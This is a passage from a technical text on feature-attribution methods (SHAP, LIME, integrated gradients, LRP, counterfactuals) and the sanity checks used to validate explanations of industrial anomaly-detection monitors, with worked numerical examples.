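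Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties: the shares and the starting value add up to the output, an absent input gets no share, and an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much in every combination. The proof takes the average scores as given. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this leaves open how to replace the removed inputs, so two programs can both compute "SHAP values" and get different results.

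SHAP needs no access to the model's internals, only the ability to run it on chosen inputs. The main difficulty is cost. Three inputs have 8 combinations, but the 51 variables of the SWaT water testbed have 2⁵¹, or about two quadrillion, and each combination needs an average over many recordings. Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible above 20 inputs. Beyond that, a program can sample random orders, or it can use KernelSHAP, which samples combinations and fits a weighted sum of the known inputs to the average scores. In this fit, a combination of k known inputs has the weight

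(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ],

where C(d, k) is the number of combinations of that size. With 51 inputs, a combination with one known input counts 49 times as much as one with two. If the program fitted all the combinations, the result would equal the Shapley values exactly. With a sample of 2,000 combinations and 100 recordings to fill in from, explaining one output takes 200,000 runs of the model.

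TreeSHAP speeds up the computation for tree ensembles by using the structure of the trees. It computes exact values in time proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that is on the order of 400,000 steps, regardless of the number of sensors. TreeSHAP requires access to the trees.

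### LIME

LIME also needs only queries. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit its local surrogate in four steps.

1. Create perturbed versions of the input by removing random subsets of its parts.
2. Run the black box f on each version z.
3. Give each version a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is a width that the engineer chooses.
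4. Select a limited number of parts and fit a weighted sum g to the outputs, making Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

The coefficients of g are the attributions, and they depend on the width σ. Suppose the program uses each of the detector's eight combinations once. If σ is very large, all eight have equal weight and the coefficients are 0.45 for T, 0.30 for I and 0.05 for F. These match the Shapley values here only because no effect in this detector needs all three inputs at once. If σ is very small, only the actual input and the three versions with one input removed matter, and the coefficients are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10, the same as for occlusion. Temperature ranks first in both cases, but on a model with stronger interactions the order can change too. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for choosing such settings heuristically, and KernelSHAP is in effect LIME with the weights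 that produce Shapley values.

Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 perturbed versions per explanation. On a 2016 laptop, this took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for a large image network. Computers are faster now, but most of the time still goes to the repeated model runs. A straight-line fit can be poor even close to the input, for example where an alarm switches on and off again within a narrow band. The program can measure how far g is from f on the perturbed versions, and engineers should discard explanations with a large error.

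### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Neural-network software can compute the gradients for all inputs in one backward pass, because training also uses them. But gradients alone make poor attributions. Suppose an alarm score stays at 0 up to 60 °C, rises by 0.05 per degree to 1 at 80 °C, and then stays at 1. At 90 °C the gradient is zero, although the high temperature is the only reason for the alarm.

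Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The path from the 50 °C reference to 90 °C is 40 degrees long, and the slope is 0.05 on half of it and zero on the other half. The average slope is therefore 0.025, and the attribution is 40 × 0.025 = 1, the full rise in the score. With several inputs, all of them move from their reference values to their actual values together, each covering the same fraction of its path at every step.

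The program approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral to within 5%. Engineers can check the accuracy for their own model because the exact attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). If the computed attributions do not, the program needs more steps.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different answers with the same reference. For example, a model might output the lower of two readings, where the first rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives the first reading all the credit because it is the lower one all along the straight path from the reference. The Shapley value gives each reading half because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other is somewhat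 subjective. They had also argued that integrated gradients follows uniquely from a set of desirable properties, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides four sets of properties that do single it out within a class of methods.

Integrated gradients suit neural networks but not ordinary tree ensembles, whose output is piecewise constant, with a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Valves and pumps with only two states are also a problem, because the path from a closed to an open valve includes inputs such as "30% open". The network received no such inputs in training, so its gradients there may mean little.

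### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the network's output score and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the inputs. If a unit j has received the relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule divides it among the units that feed j in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ.

Here xᵢ is the output of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j. If unit j has a relevance of 0.60 and two units contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 0.45 and 0.15. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

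The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 3.0 and −2.9, the divisor is only 0.1, and the two units receive 18 and −17.4. The ε-rule variant therefore adds a small constant to the divisor. With a constant of 0.5, the units receive 3.0 and −2.9, but these add up to 0.1 instead of 0.60. Another variant, the γ-rule, gives positive contributions more weight. Engineers often use different rules in different layers and should record which rule they used in each.

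LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass per output, but it requires the most access to the model because the program must read every weight and intermediate value. Its layer-by-layer calculation also makes it unclear whether the result describes the function or the particular network that computes it. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sarpong and Commey write that the standard rules avoid this problem for specific network designs, but that custom rules can reintroduce it. They also warn that under some rules an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. An engineer who wants to show that a monitor ignores the control-room temperature should therefore not rely on LRP alone.

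A second explanation method does not always provide independent support for the first. In networks that use ReLU units (which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero) and have no constant terms, LRP with the ε-rule reduces to multiplying each input by its gradient. The two methods will then agree even if neither explains the model well.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the actual one for which the model gives a different output. If the overheating alarm comes on at a score of 0.5, the program searches for readings z that

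minimise distance(x, z) subject to f(z) < 0.5.

Suppose the actual readings are 92 °C, 14 A and 1,200 revolutions per minute. The search might find that the alarm would be off at 84 °C with the other readings unchanged. The distance has to put degrees, amperes and revolutions on a common scale, for example by dividing each change by the sensor's usual spread. A different scale can produce a different answer, such as reducing the current to 9 A. Even with a fixed distance, there may be more than one valid counterfactual, as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) notes.

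A counterfactual must be physically possible if it is used to advise operators. At 14 A and an unchanged fan speed, the motor may be unable to stay at 84 °C, so this counterfactual would be bad advice. It is still useful to an engineer who wants to know where the model's threshold lies or what a faulty thermometer could do. To produce advice for operators, the search needs constraints, such as a simple heat balance that links the three readings.

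Searching for a counterfactual only requires querying the model, although gradients can speed up the search. The computation it needs depends on how many inputs the search may change and how closely they interact. An engineer can confirm the result by running the model once on the suggested input, which makes a counterfactual easier to check than an attribution. It is much harder to check that no closer counterfactual exists, because an ordinary search may have missed one. Proving this requires formal methods, which can also produce abductive explanations, which are sets of readings that fix the output regardless of the other readings.

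### Replacement data and correlated sensors

The data that an attribution method substitutes for the real inputs can affect the attribution as much as the method does. SHAP and LIME have to replace the inputs they remove with other values, although *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) lists them as not needing a baseline, unlike integrated gradients. An engineer who doesn't choose these values gets the software's defaults.

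An explanation compares the actual input with a reference, and the choice of reference affects how much credit each reading gets. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two readings, both of which are 1. With a reference of 0 and 0, integrated gradients give each reading half the credit. With a reference of 1 and 0, they give all of it to the second reading, because the first is unchanged. Similarly, if a motor overheats under heavy load, a reference from an idle motor will give much of the credit to the high current, while a reference from normal operation under heavy load will make the temperature stand out, because the current hardly differs. Both answers are correct, but an engineer who wants to know why the alarm came on during this run and not during other heavy runs needs the comparison with normal heavy-load operation.

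Zero is rarely a good reference value for sensor data. In a pressurised pipe, zero bar means a burst or a failed gauge. If software has rescaled each sensor's readings so that their average is zero, a value of zero for a two-position valve means it is neither open nor closed. Using real recordings as the reference avoids both problems.

They leave the question of whether the replacement values should fit the known ones. With independent replacement, the program takes them from any recording in the chosen set. With conditional replacement, it takes them only from situations in which the known inputs have their actual values. Papers usually call the first "interventional" or "marginal" and the second "observational" or "conditional". In formulas, the average scores are

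independent: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

where E means the average, x_S are the actual values of the known inputs, and X stands for values from the recordings. The two agree if the inputs are independent of one another, which plant sensors hardly ever are.

Suppose a model outputs the reading of sensor 1. It does not use sensor 2, which is an exact copy of sensor 1. Both sensors read 1 now and 0 on average.

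| Known inputs | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Share of sensor 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of sensor 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the row for sensor 2 differs. Under conditional replacement, if sensor 2 reads 1, sensor 1 must read 1 as well, so the average output is 1. Sensor 2 receives half the credit although the model never uses it.

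Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it with independent replacement, assuming that the inputs are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that independent replacement is itself the right definition. They reasoned that an attribution should describe how the output changes when someone changes the model's input, and that changing one input of a program does not change the others. They wrote the paper partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

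Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) took a middle position in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, testing both kinds of replacement on two tasks. The first used a model that estimated borrowers' risk of default. They set each applicant's features to the average one by one, starting with the feature that had the largest attribution. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent replacement, because conditional replacement had given credit to features that the model barely used. In the second task, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that used only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional replacement identified more of the 40 because it also gave credit to genes that the model had left out. They concluded that independent replacement is "true to the model" and conditional replacement is "true to the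 data".

For validation, engineers should normally use independent replacement, because they want to know what the model itself depends on. In the example, the output will stick if sensor 1 sticks but will not change if sensor 2 does. An engineer who saw equal shares might wrongly believe that the model had a backup. Conditional replacement suits questions about the plant, such as which sensors carry information about a fault and could replace a broken one.

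Like a sweep, however, independent replacement can create states that cannot occur. If two thermometers sit on the same bearing, the program may pair an actual reading of 90 °C with a replacement of 40 °C. The model never saw such a pair in training, so its output there was unconstrained. A second model with the formula x₁ + 10 × (x₁ − x₂) gives exactly the same output as the first when the sensors agree. Yet independent replacement gives the sensors shares of 11 and −10 in this model, because it tests the model on pairs that disagree. Conditional replacement gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both models, so it cannot distinguish them.

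Shares of 11 and −10 look absurd for a total change of 1 and have no bearing on normal operation, but if sensor 2 fails and reads 0 while sensor 1 reads 1, the second model's output will jump to 11. As with sweeps, engineers have to decide whether a failed or forged sensor could report the combinations behind such an attribution. The attribution has uncovered a weakness if one could, and is otherwise an artefact of the method.

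Conditional replacement avoids such states but needs a second model of how the sensors depend on one another (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020). Any errors in that second model end up in the attribution. Conditional replacement can also take a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues derived exact conditional values for linear models with normally distributed inputs, and even in this simple case the computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

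Two precautions reduce the problem without a second model. The program can take all the replaced values from the same recorded moment, so they at least fit one another. Engineers can also group closely linked sensors, so that the program keeps or replaces them together. The two thermometers then receive one joint share, and no tested state contains a mismatched pair. But the result doesn't show which of the two the model relies on, so if that matters, engineers then have to test each sensor separately.

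*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third kind of replacement for cases where people know which inputs affect which others. For example, opening a valve raises the flow, so replacement values for the flow should fit a known valve position. A higher flow reading does not open the valve, so replacement values for the valve need not fit a known flow. The method also separates an input's direct effect on the output from its effect through other inputs. A plant's piping drawings often contain the causal knowledge this requires.

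### Single points, windows and signal components

The overheating detector had three inputs and one output, whereas a monitor that reads SWaT's 51 variables over 60 time steps has 3,060 inputs. It also has many outputs if it raises alarms by predicting every sensor's next value and adding up the errors. Fung and colleagues describe earlier work that applied SHAP to such detectors by explaining only the prediction for the sensor with the largest error. The attribution then shows which past readings led to that prediction, so engineers should not read it directly as a list of faulty sensors.

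The most direct approach scores each sensor at each time step. This gives the finest detail, but replacing a single temperature reading in a smooth curve creates a spike that no real motor could produce. The spike may change the model's output too much. It may also barely change the output, because the neighbouring readings carry nearly the same information, and then every point seems unimportant even if the curve as a whole determines the output.

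Engineers often combine explanation scores after computing them. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) explains a neural network that identifies faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. It applies integrated gradients and SHAP, and for each method averages each variable's scores over the first 100 samples after a fault began. For a disturbance in the reactor's cooling water, both methods gave their highest scores to the reactor temperature and the cooling-water flow, though in opposite order. For a disturbance in the composition of a feed stream, integrated gradients pointed to the reactor's cooling system, while SHAP pointed to the compressor and to the cooling water of another vessel.

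Averages like these are easy to read but don't show when each sensor affected the score. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel out. If a sensor raises the score by 0.3 in one sample and lowers it by 0.3 in the next, its signed average is zero. The average of the absolute values is 0.3, so reporting both is useful.

It is usually better to group the time steps before computing the attribution, so that the program keeps or replaces a whole stretch of the recording at once. Jutte and Odyurt mention TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP, extensions of SHAP that assign contributions to points and segments of a time series to save computation and account for dependence over time. Grouping 60 time steps into six segments reduces the inputs from 3,060 to 306. If the program also treats all the sensors in a segment as one group, there are six inputs and only 64 combinations, few enough to compute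 the attribution exactly.

Segment boundaries should follow from what engineers expect of the model. If closing a valve should affect the alarm after 5 to 20 seconds, boundaries at 5 and 20 seconds before the prediction let them compare the valve's share of the attribution inside that interval with its share outside. Equal segments of 15 seconds would mix the two. Replacing a segment may also create a sudden jump where it meets the original recording. If the model is sensitive to jumps, they may account for part of the attribution. Engineers can check this by moving the boundaries slightly and recomputing the attribution.

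Some questions about a signal have nothing to do with when something happened. A vibration or current signal can differ from normal in its average level, in its short peaks or in its rapid fluctuations, and each may run through the whole recording. C-SHAP assigns Shapley values to components like these. For their study of the current that a small computer draws, Jutte and Odyurt split the signal into five named components:

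signal = levels + peaks + scale × (low frequency + high frequency).

Their program first detects points where the signal's behaviour changes and takes the average between them as the level. It then removes outliers as peaks. The scale is the largest absolute value of what is left. A moving average over 75 points gives the low-frequency part, and the remainder is the high-frequency part. They also considered standard mathematical decompositions, but one could not represent the sudden jumps in their data, and another produced components that were hard to interpret.

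To remove a component, the program replaces it with the same component from a training recording and reconstructs the signal. Jutte and Odyurt rejected zeros as replacements because a real signal always has some high-frequency content. They took 30 recordings, five from each of six scenarios with the same type of processor core and the same number of rounds. Five components have only 32 combinations, so they could compute exact Shapley values. From these values, they found that the classifier relied mostly on the levels.

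The result depends on which components engineers define. If a fault changes the timing between two peaks, a decomposition with a single "peaks" component can show that peaks matter but not that their timing does. Components from different recordings may also combine into a signal the machine could never produce, such as the level of an idle machine with the fluctuations of a busy one. Choosing replacements from similar operating conditions, as Jutte and Odyurt did, makes this less likely.

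### Choosing a method

Engineers choose an explanation method based on what they want to know, then narrow the options by how much access they have to the model. A supplier may let a plant operator run a model but not see its weights, which rules out LRP and usually integrated gradients. The table shows the computation needed to explain one output.

| What engineers want to know | Method | Access | Cost | Choices to record |
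|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much each sensor contributed, compared with other recordings | SHAP | Queries; the trees for TreeSHAP | 2ᵈ combinations if exact, often thousands if sampled, each averaged over the recordings; far less for trees | Recordings used, kind of replacement, sensor groups |
| Which simple weighted sum imitates the model nearby | LIME | Queries | Thousands of model runs | Width, way of perturbing, error of the fit |
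| How the output builds up from a reference state | Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations | Reference state, number of steps |
| How the score traces back through a network | LRP | All weights and intermediate values | One forward and one backward pass | Rule for each layer |
| What small change would switch the alarm off | Counterfactual search | Queries; gradients help | Varies with the search | Distance, physical constraints |
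| Which stretch of time mattered | SHAP on segments | Queries | 64 combinations for six segments | Boundaries, source of replaced segments |
| Which aspect of the signal mattered | C-SHAP | Queries and a decomposition | 32 combinations for five components | Components, source of replaced components |

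## Checking that the explanation matches the model

An attribution program scores every sensor, even if the scores do not describe the model. If outlet pressure ranks highest, as the engineers expected, they may accept the result without checking whether the monitor depends on pressure. The table lists six checks in the order engineers would normally run them. The early checks only require rerunning the explanation, while the last requires training another model.

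| Check | Result that counts as a pass | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat with new random seeds | The differences engineers want to interpret exceed the variation between runs | Every run may share the same error |
| Change the input slightly | Changes within sensor accuracy leave the leading sensors and their signs the same, unless the output also jumps | An explanation that ignores the model is perfectly stable |
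| Randomize the model's weights | The explanation changes substantially, in sign and in order of size | Dependence on the weights does not make an explanation accurate |
| Remove the top-ranked inputs | The output changes more than when the same number of random inputs is missing | Overlapping sensors and impossible readings distort the result |
| Compare methods | Methods that address the same question name the same leading sensors with the same signs | The methods may share a flaw |
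| Plant a known defect | The explanation reveals the defect and gives no such signal for a sound model | The result covers only defects that somebody thought of planting |

### New seeds and small input changes

KernelSHAP and LIME draw random samples, so two runs on the same alarm give slightly different scores. Engineers can repeat the explanation 20 times, drawing new reference recordings and new combinations of inputs each time, and calculate how much each score varies. If pressure averages 0.30 and flow 0.27, and both typically vary by 0.04, engineers cannot tell from a single run which contributes more. Sampling error usually halves when the number of samples quadruples, so reducing the variation to 0.01 would take about sixteen times as many samples.

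*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) increased the number of samples until the scores barely changed. LIME needed 3,000 samples on tables with 7 and 20 inputs but only 500 on short news texts, so a setting that works for one model may not suit another. TreeSHAP with a fixed set of recordings gives the same answer every time, so it passes this check automatically.

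For the second check, engineers move each reading at random within its sensor's accuracy and recompute the explanation with the same seed. Günther and colleagues define an explanation E of a model f as locally stable if

‖E(f, x) − E(f, y)‖ ≤ δ × ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y within a distance r of the input of interest. The constant δ limits how fast the explanation may change. A hundred random variations can reveal a violation but cannot prove that none exists.

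If motor temperature's share of the explanation drops from 0.45 to 0.10 while the alarm score stays at 0.90, engineers should not base a conclusion on either share. If the alarm score also jumps, the explanation may be right, but the model reacts too strongly to sensor noise.

### Randomized weights

A neural network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so an explanation that stays the same when random numbers replace the weights cannot be describing what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by randomizing the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, from the output down, and comparing each new explanation with the original. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, their largest network. They also randomized single layers while keeping the others fixed.

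When the model's weights were randomized, the explanations from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight image regions. Explanations from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backpropagation. The pictures from these last two methods looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector does without using any model.

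With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately, but their ranking by size stayed similar, and a bird in the photograph remained recognisable. The reason can be seen in a model that is just a weighted sum, where each sensor's attribution, under integrated gradients or under SHAP with independent replacement, is its weight multiplied by the reading's distance from the reference.

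| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from reference | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trained weight | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Attribution, trained model | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Random weight | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Attribution, random model | −2.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Ranking the sensors by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, gives the same order for both models, because sensor 1 is so far from its reference that almost any weight puts it first. During a fault, the affected sensor is often the one with the most unusual reading. An attribution that points to the right sensor in a water plant may therefore reflect the unusual reading more than what the model learned. Engineers should run the test on fault recordings and compare the scores with and without their signs.

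Tree ensembles have no weights to randomize, but Adebayo and colleagues also used a test that works on them. They shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels. The network trained on shuffled labels could only guess on new images, but its integrated-gradients explanations still showed the shapes of the handwritten digits, and an analyst might have accepted them as genuine.

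*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the 2018 checks depends on the data. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on specially constructed images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A method's result on photographs therefore doesn't establish whether it would pass or fail on vibration signals.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted both tests to networks that locate objects in images. Developers of new explanation methods now use weight randomization to support their proposals. In *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), explanations correlated less with the original as more of the network was randomized, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also reports low similarity after randomization. Both results concern images and come from the methods' own developers.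 Engineers who want to use any of these methods on a plant need to repeat the test on their own model.

### Removing the top-ranked inputs

If an attribution correctly identifies the most important inputs, replacing those inputs first should change the output quickly. The overheating detector from the previous section had a score of 0.90, and SHAP ranked its inputs in the order temperature, current, fan speed. Replacing them in that order lowers the score to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. Replacing them in reverse order lowers it to 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10. The score drops faster in the SHAP order, so the ranking passes this check.

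The check works less well when sensors back each other up. If a monitor outputs the higher of two thermometer readings and both show 90 °C, replacing one with a normal reading of 40 °C changes nothing. SHAP correctly gives each thermometer half the credit, but the effect appears only if engineers replace both readings. Engineers should replace the readings of linked sensors together. They should also use replacement data that were not used to compute the attribution, because otherwise the check repeats part of that calculation.

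As with SHAP itself, replacing inputs can create impossible readings. The Remove and Retrain procedure avoids this by comparing new models trained with and without the top-ranked inputs. Krishna and colleagues object that people who need an explanation often have no access to the model. Redundant sensors cause another problem. A retrained monitor can use the second thermometer instead of the first, so its accuracy stays the same even if the original monitor depended entirely on the first.

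### Agreement between methods

Many practitioners check one explanation method against another. Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed at American technology and finance companies, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviews led to six measures of agreement. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k.

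Stricter versions count an input only if it also has the same sign, the same rank or both. The remaining two measures compare the order of a chosen set of inputs.

The team applied these measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. On a network that sorts news texts by topic, most pairs of methods ranked the same word in the same place in fewer than 10% of the top 11 positions. That is low but better than chance, since the texts averaged about 44 words and two random rankings would match in about 2% of positions.

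On COMPAS data, which has seven inputs, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Agreement on the top five inputs was higher, but any two lists of five chosen from seven inputs share at least three. Engineers who compare top-five lists for a model with few inputs can therefore get a high agreement score even from unrelated methods.

Agreement between explanation tools also depends on the size of the input parts they score. When LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same marked regions of photographs, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, scored individual pixels, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.001.

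Some of this disagreement arises because the methods correctly measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient × input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure only the slope near the input, which is zero for an alarm score that has levelled off, while the other two also multiply by the input or its distance from a reference. A fair comparison needs methods that measure the same thing, with the same reference and sensor groups. If they still disagree about a sensor, engineers can resolve the disagreement by varying that sensor and recording the output.

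Practitioners often choose between conflicting explanations without measuring fidelity. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations. The most common reasons for preferring one were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and a match with intuition (32%). Of the 14 participants who said they met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules such as a favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The sample is small, but choosing by intuition is particularly risky in validation because engineers will tend to reject an explanation that shows the model violating their expectations.

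Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they are accurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds this agreement to a model's training objective. A developer can then adjust how much the methods agree, so high agreement on such a model does not independently confirm any of them.

### Planting a known defect

In practice nobody knows the correct explanation of a black box, so engineers can instead train a model with a deliberate defect and check whether the explanation exposes it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all training images of one class, so that a network could recognise the class by the artefact.

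They then confirmed that the defect had taken hold. For images that the network did not assign to the affected class, they added the artefact and measured

spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to that class.

A network counted as defective above 0.85 and as sound below 0.1 for every artefact and class. Without this step, an explanation might have failed only because the network had ignored the artefact.

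The table gives the results for a hospital tag on hand X-rays. The numbers measure how similar two pictures are. By the team's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network, image with tag: explanation and true position of the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
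| Sound network, image with tag: explanation and position of the tag | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Image without tag: explanations of the defective and the sound network | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The explanations highlighted the tag for the defective network, but also for the sound network, which ignored it. An engineer who saw the highlighted tag could easily reject a sound model. Guided Backpropagation, which failed weight randomization, located the tag best, probably because it traces sharp edges in the image regardless of the network. A good result on one check therefore cannot replace the others.

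On images without the tag, there was nothing for an explanation to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods do not reveal artefacts the user does not already suspect. That conclusion is somewhat disputable, because the low values for gradients and integrated gradients mean that the two networks' explanations did differ. But an engineer rarely has a sound network for comparison, and two sound networks can also produce different explanations. Even users who knew about the blurred background had difficulty detecting it.

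The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned one group about possible artefacts.

| What participants saw | Median for defective model, no warning | Median for defective model, warning | Median for sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 |
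| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Explanations made participants who had not been warned doubt the model more, but not enough to reject it. Only TCAV led participants to reject the model, and only after a warning. TCAV measures how much a network relies on a concept that the user names, so someone must already suspect the right artefact.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more favourable view, arguing that some explanations may reveal artefacts the user does not know about. It proposes a score for comparing types of explanation in this situation. Adebayo and colleagues note that their results may not apply to time series.

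Engineers can run the same experiment on a pump monitor. They add a faint electrical hum to every training recording that contains a fault, retrain the monitor and then add the hum to healthy recordings. If the monitor now raises an alarm for most of these, it has learned to treat the hum as a sign of a fault. Following the team's guidance, the engineers should compute explanations of the fault alarm for recordings that contain the hum. A colleague who does not know about the hum should interpret the explanations. The engineers should include some explanations from a monitor without the defect, to count how often the colleague reports a defect that is not there.

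The hum also lets the engineers check whether the form of the explanation suits the defect. Because the hum runs through the whole recording, scores for separate time segments might look normal, while scores for signal components could point to the right frequency range. Even a successful experiment gives only indirect evidence about the monitor the plant will use, because the engineers tested the explanation on a different, retrained monitor.

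### What attributions cannot show in principle

An exact attribution that passes every check still leaves some questions unanswered. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the reference. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.

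The theorem concerns choices between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether the alarm score rises or falls with temperature near the current reading. A good rule for choosing between them has high sensitivity and high specificity, so it recognises both kinds of model reliably. Choosing by coin toss gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that no rule based only on these attributions can guarantee a higher sum.

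Two invented models show why. Model A's score rises steadily from 0 at 50 °C to 0.4 at 90 °C and keeps rising. Model B's score rises from 0 at 50 °C to 0.6 at 80 °C and then falls, passing 0.4 at 90 °C. With 50 °C as the reference, temperature receives an attribution of 0.4 at 90 °C in both models, but further heating raises the score in A and lowers it in B. In a third model, whose score rises and then falls back to 0 at 90 °C, temperature receives an attribution of 0 there, even though the score is still highly sensitive to it.

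The theorem describes the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight data sets. They recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model repeatedly. A sweep from 85 °C to 95 °C distinguishes A from B in a few runs. A plain gradient also gives the right direction for very small changes. Prior knowledge also helps. If the design prevents the score from falling as temperature rises, engineers can rule out model B without using an explanation tool.

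Their theorem assumes a flexible type of model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also shows that scores for whole groups can succeed where scores for single inputs fail, which is another reason to group linked sensors.

Researchers also dispute what it means for an input to matter. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) calls a set of inputs sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the current output. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any input would make it insufficient, and an input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. The paper gives the example of a small decision tree with four yes-or-no inputs, all currently 0, and an output of 0. The only minimal sufficient set consists of inputs 2, 3 and 4, so input 1 is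 irrelevant, yet it has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, and *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts such cases on data sets.

An invented monitor with the same structure shows how this happens. It has a maintenance switch and three fault indicators, and it raises an alarm if the switch is off and exactly one indicator shows a fault, because a separate system handles multiple faults. In the case explained here, the switch is off and no indicator shows a fault, so there is no alarm. These three indicator readings alone rule out an alarm, whatever the switch position. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, the Shapley values are +0.172 for the switch and −0.120 for each indicator. They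 add up to −0.1875, the difference between the current output of 0 and the average output of 3/16.

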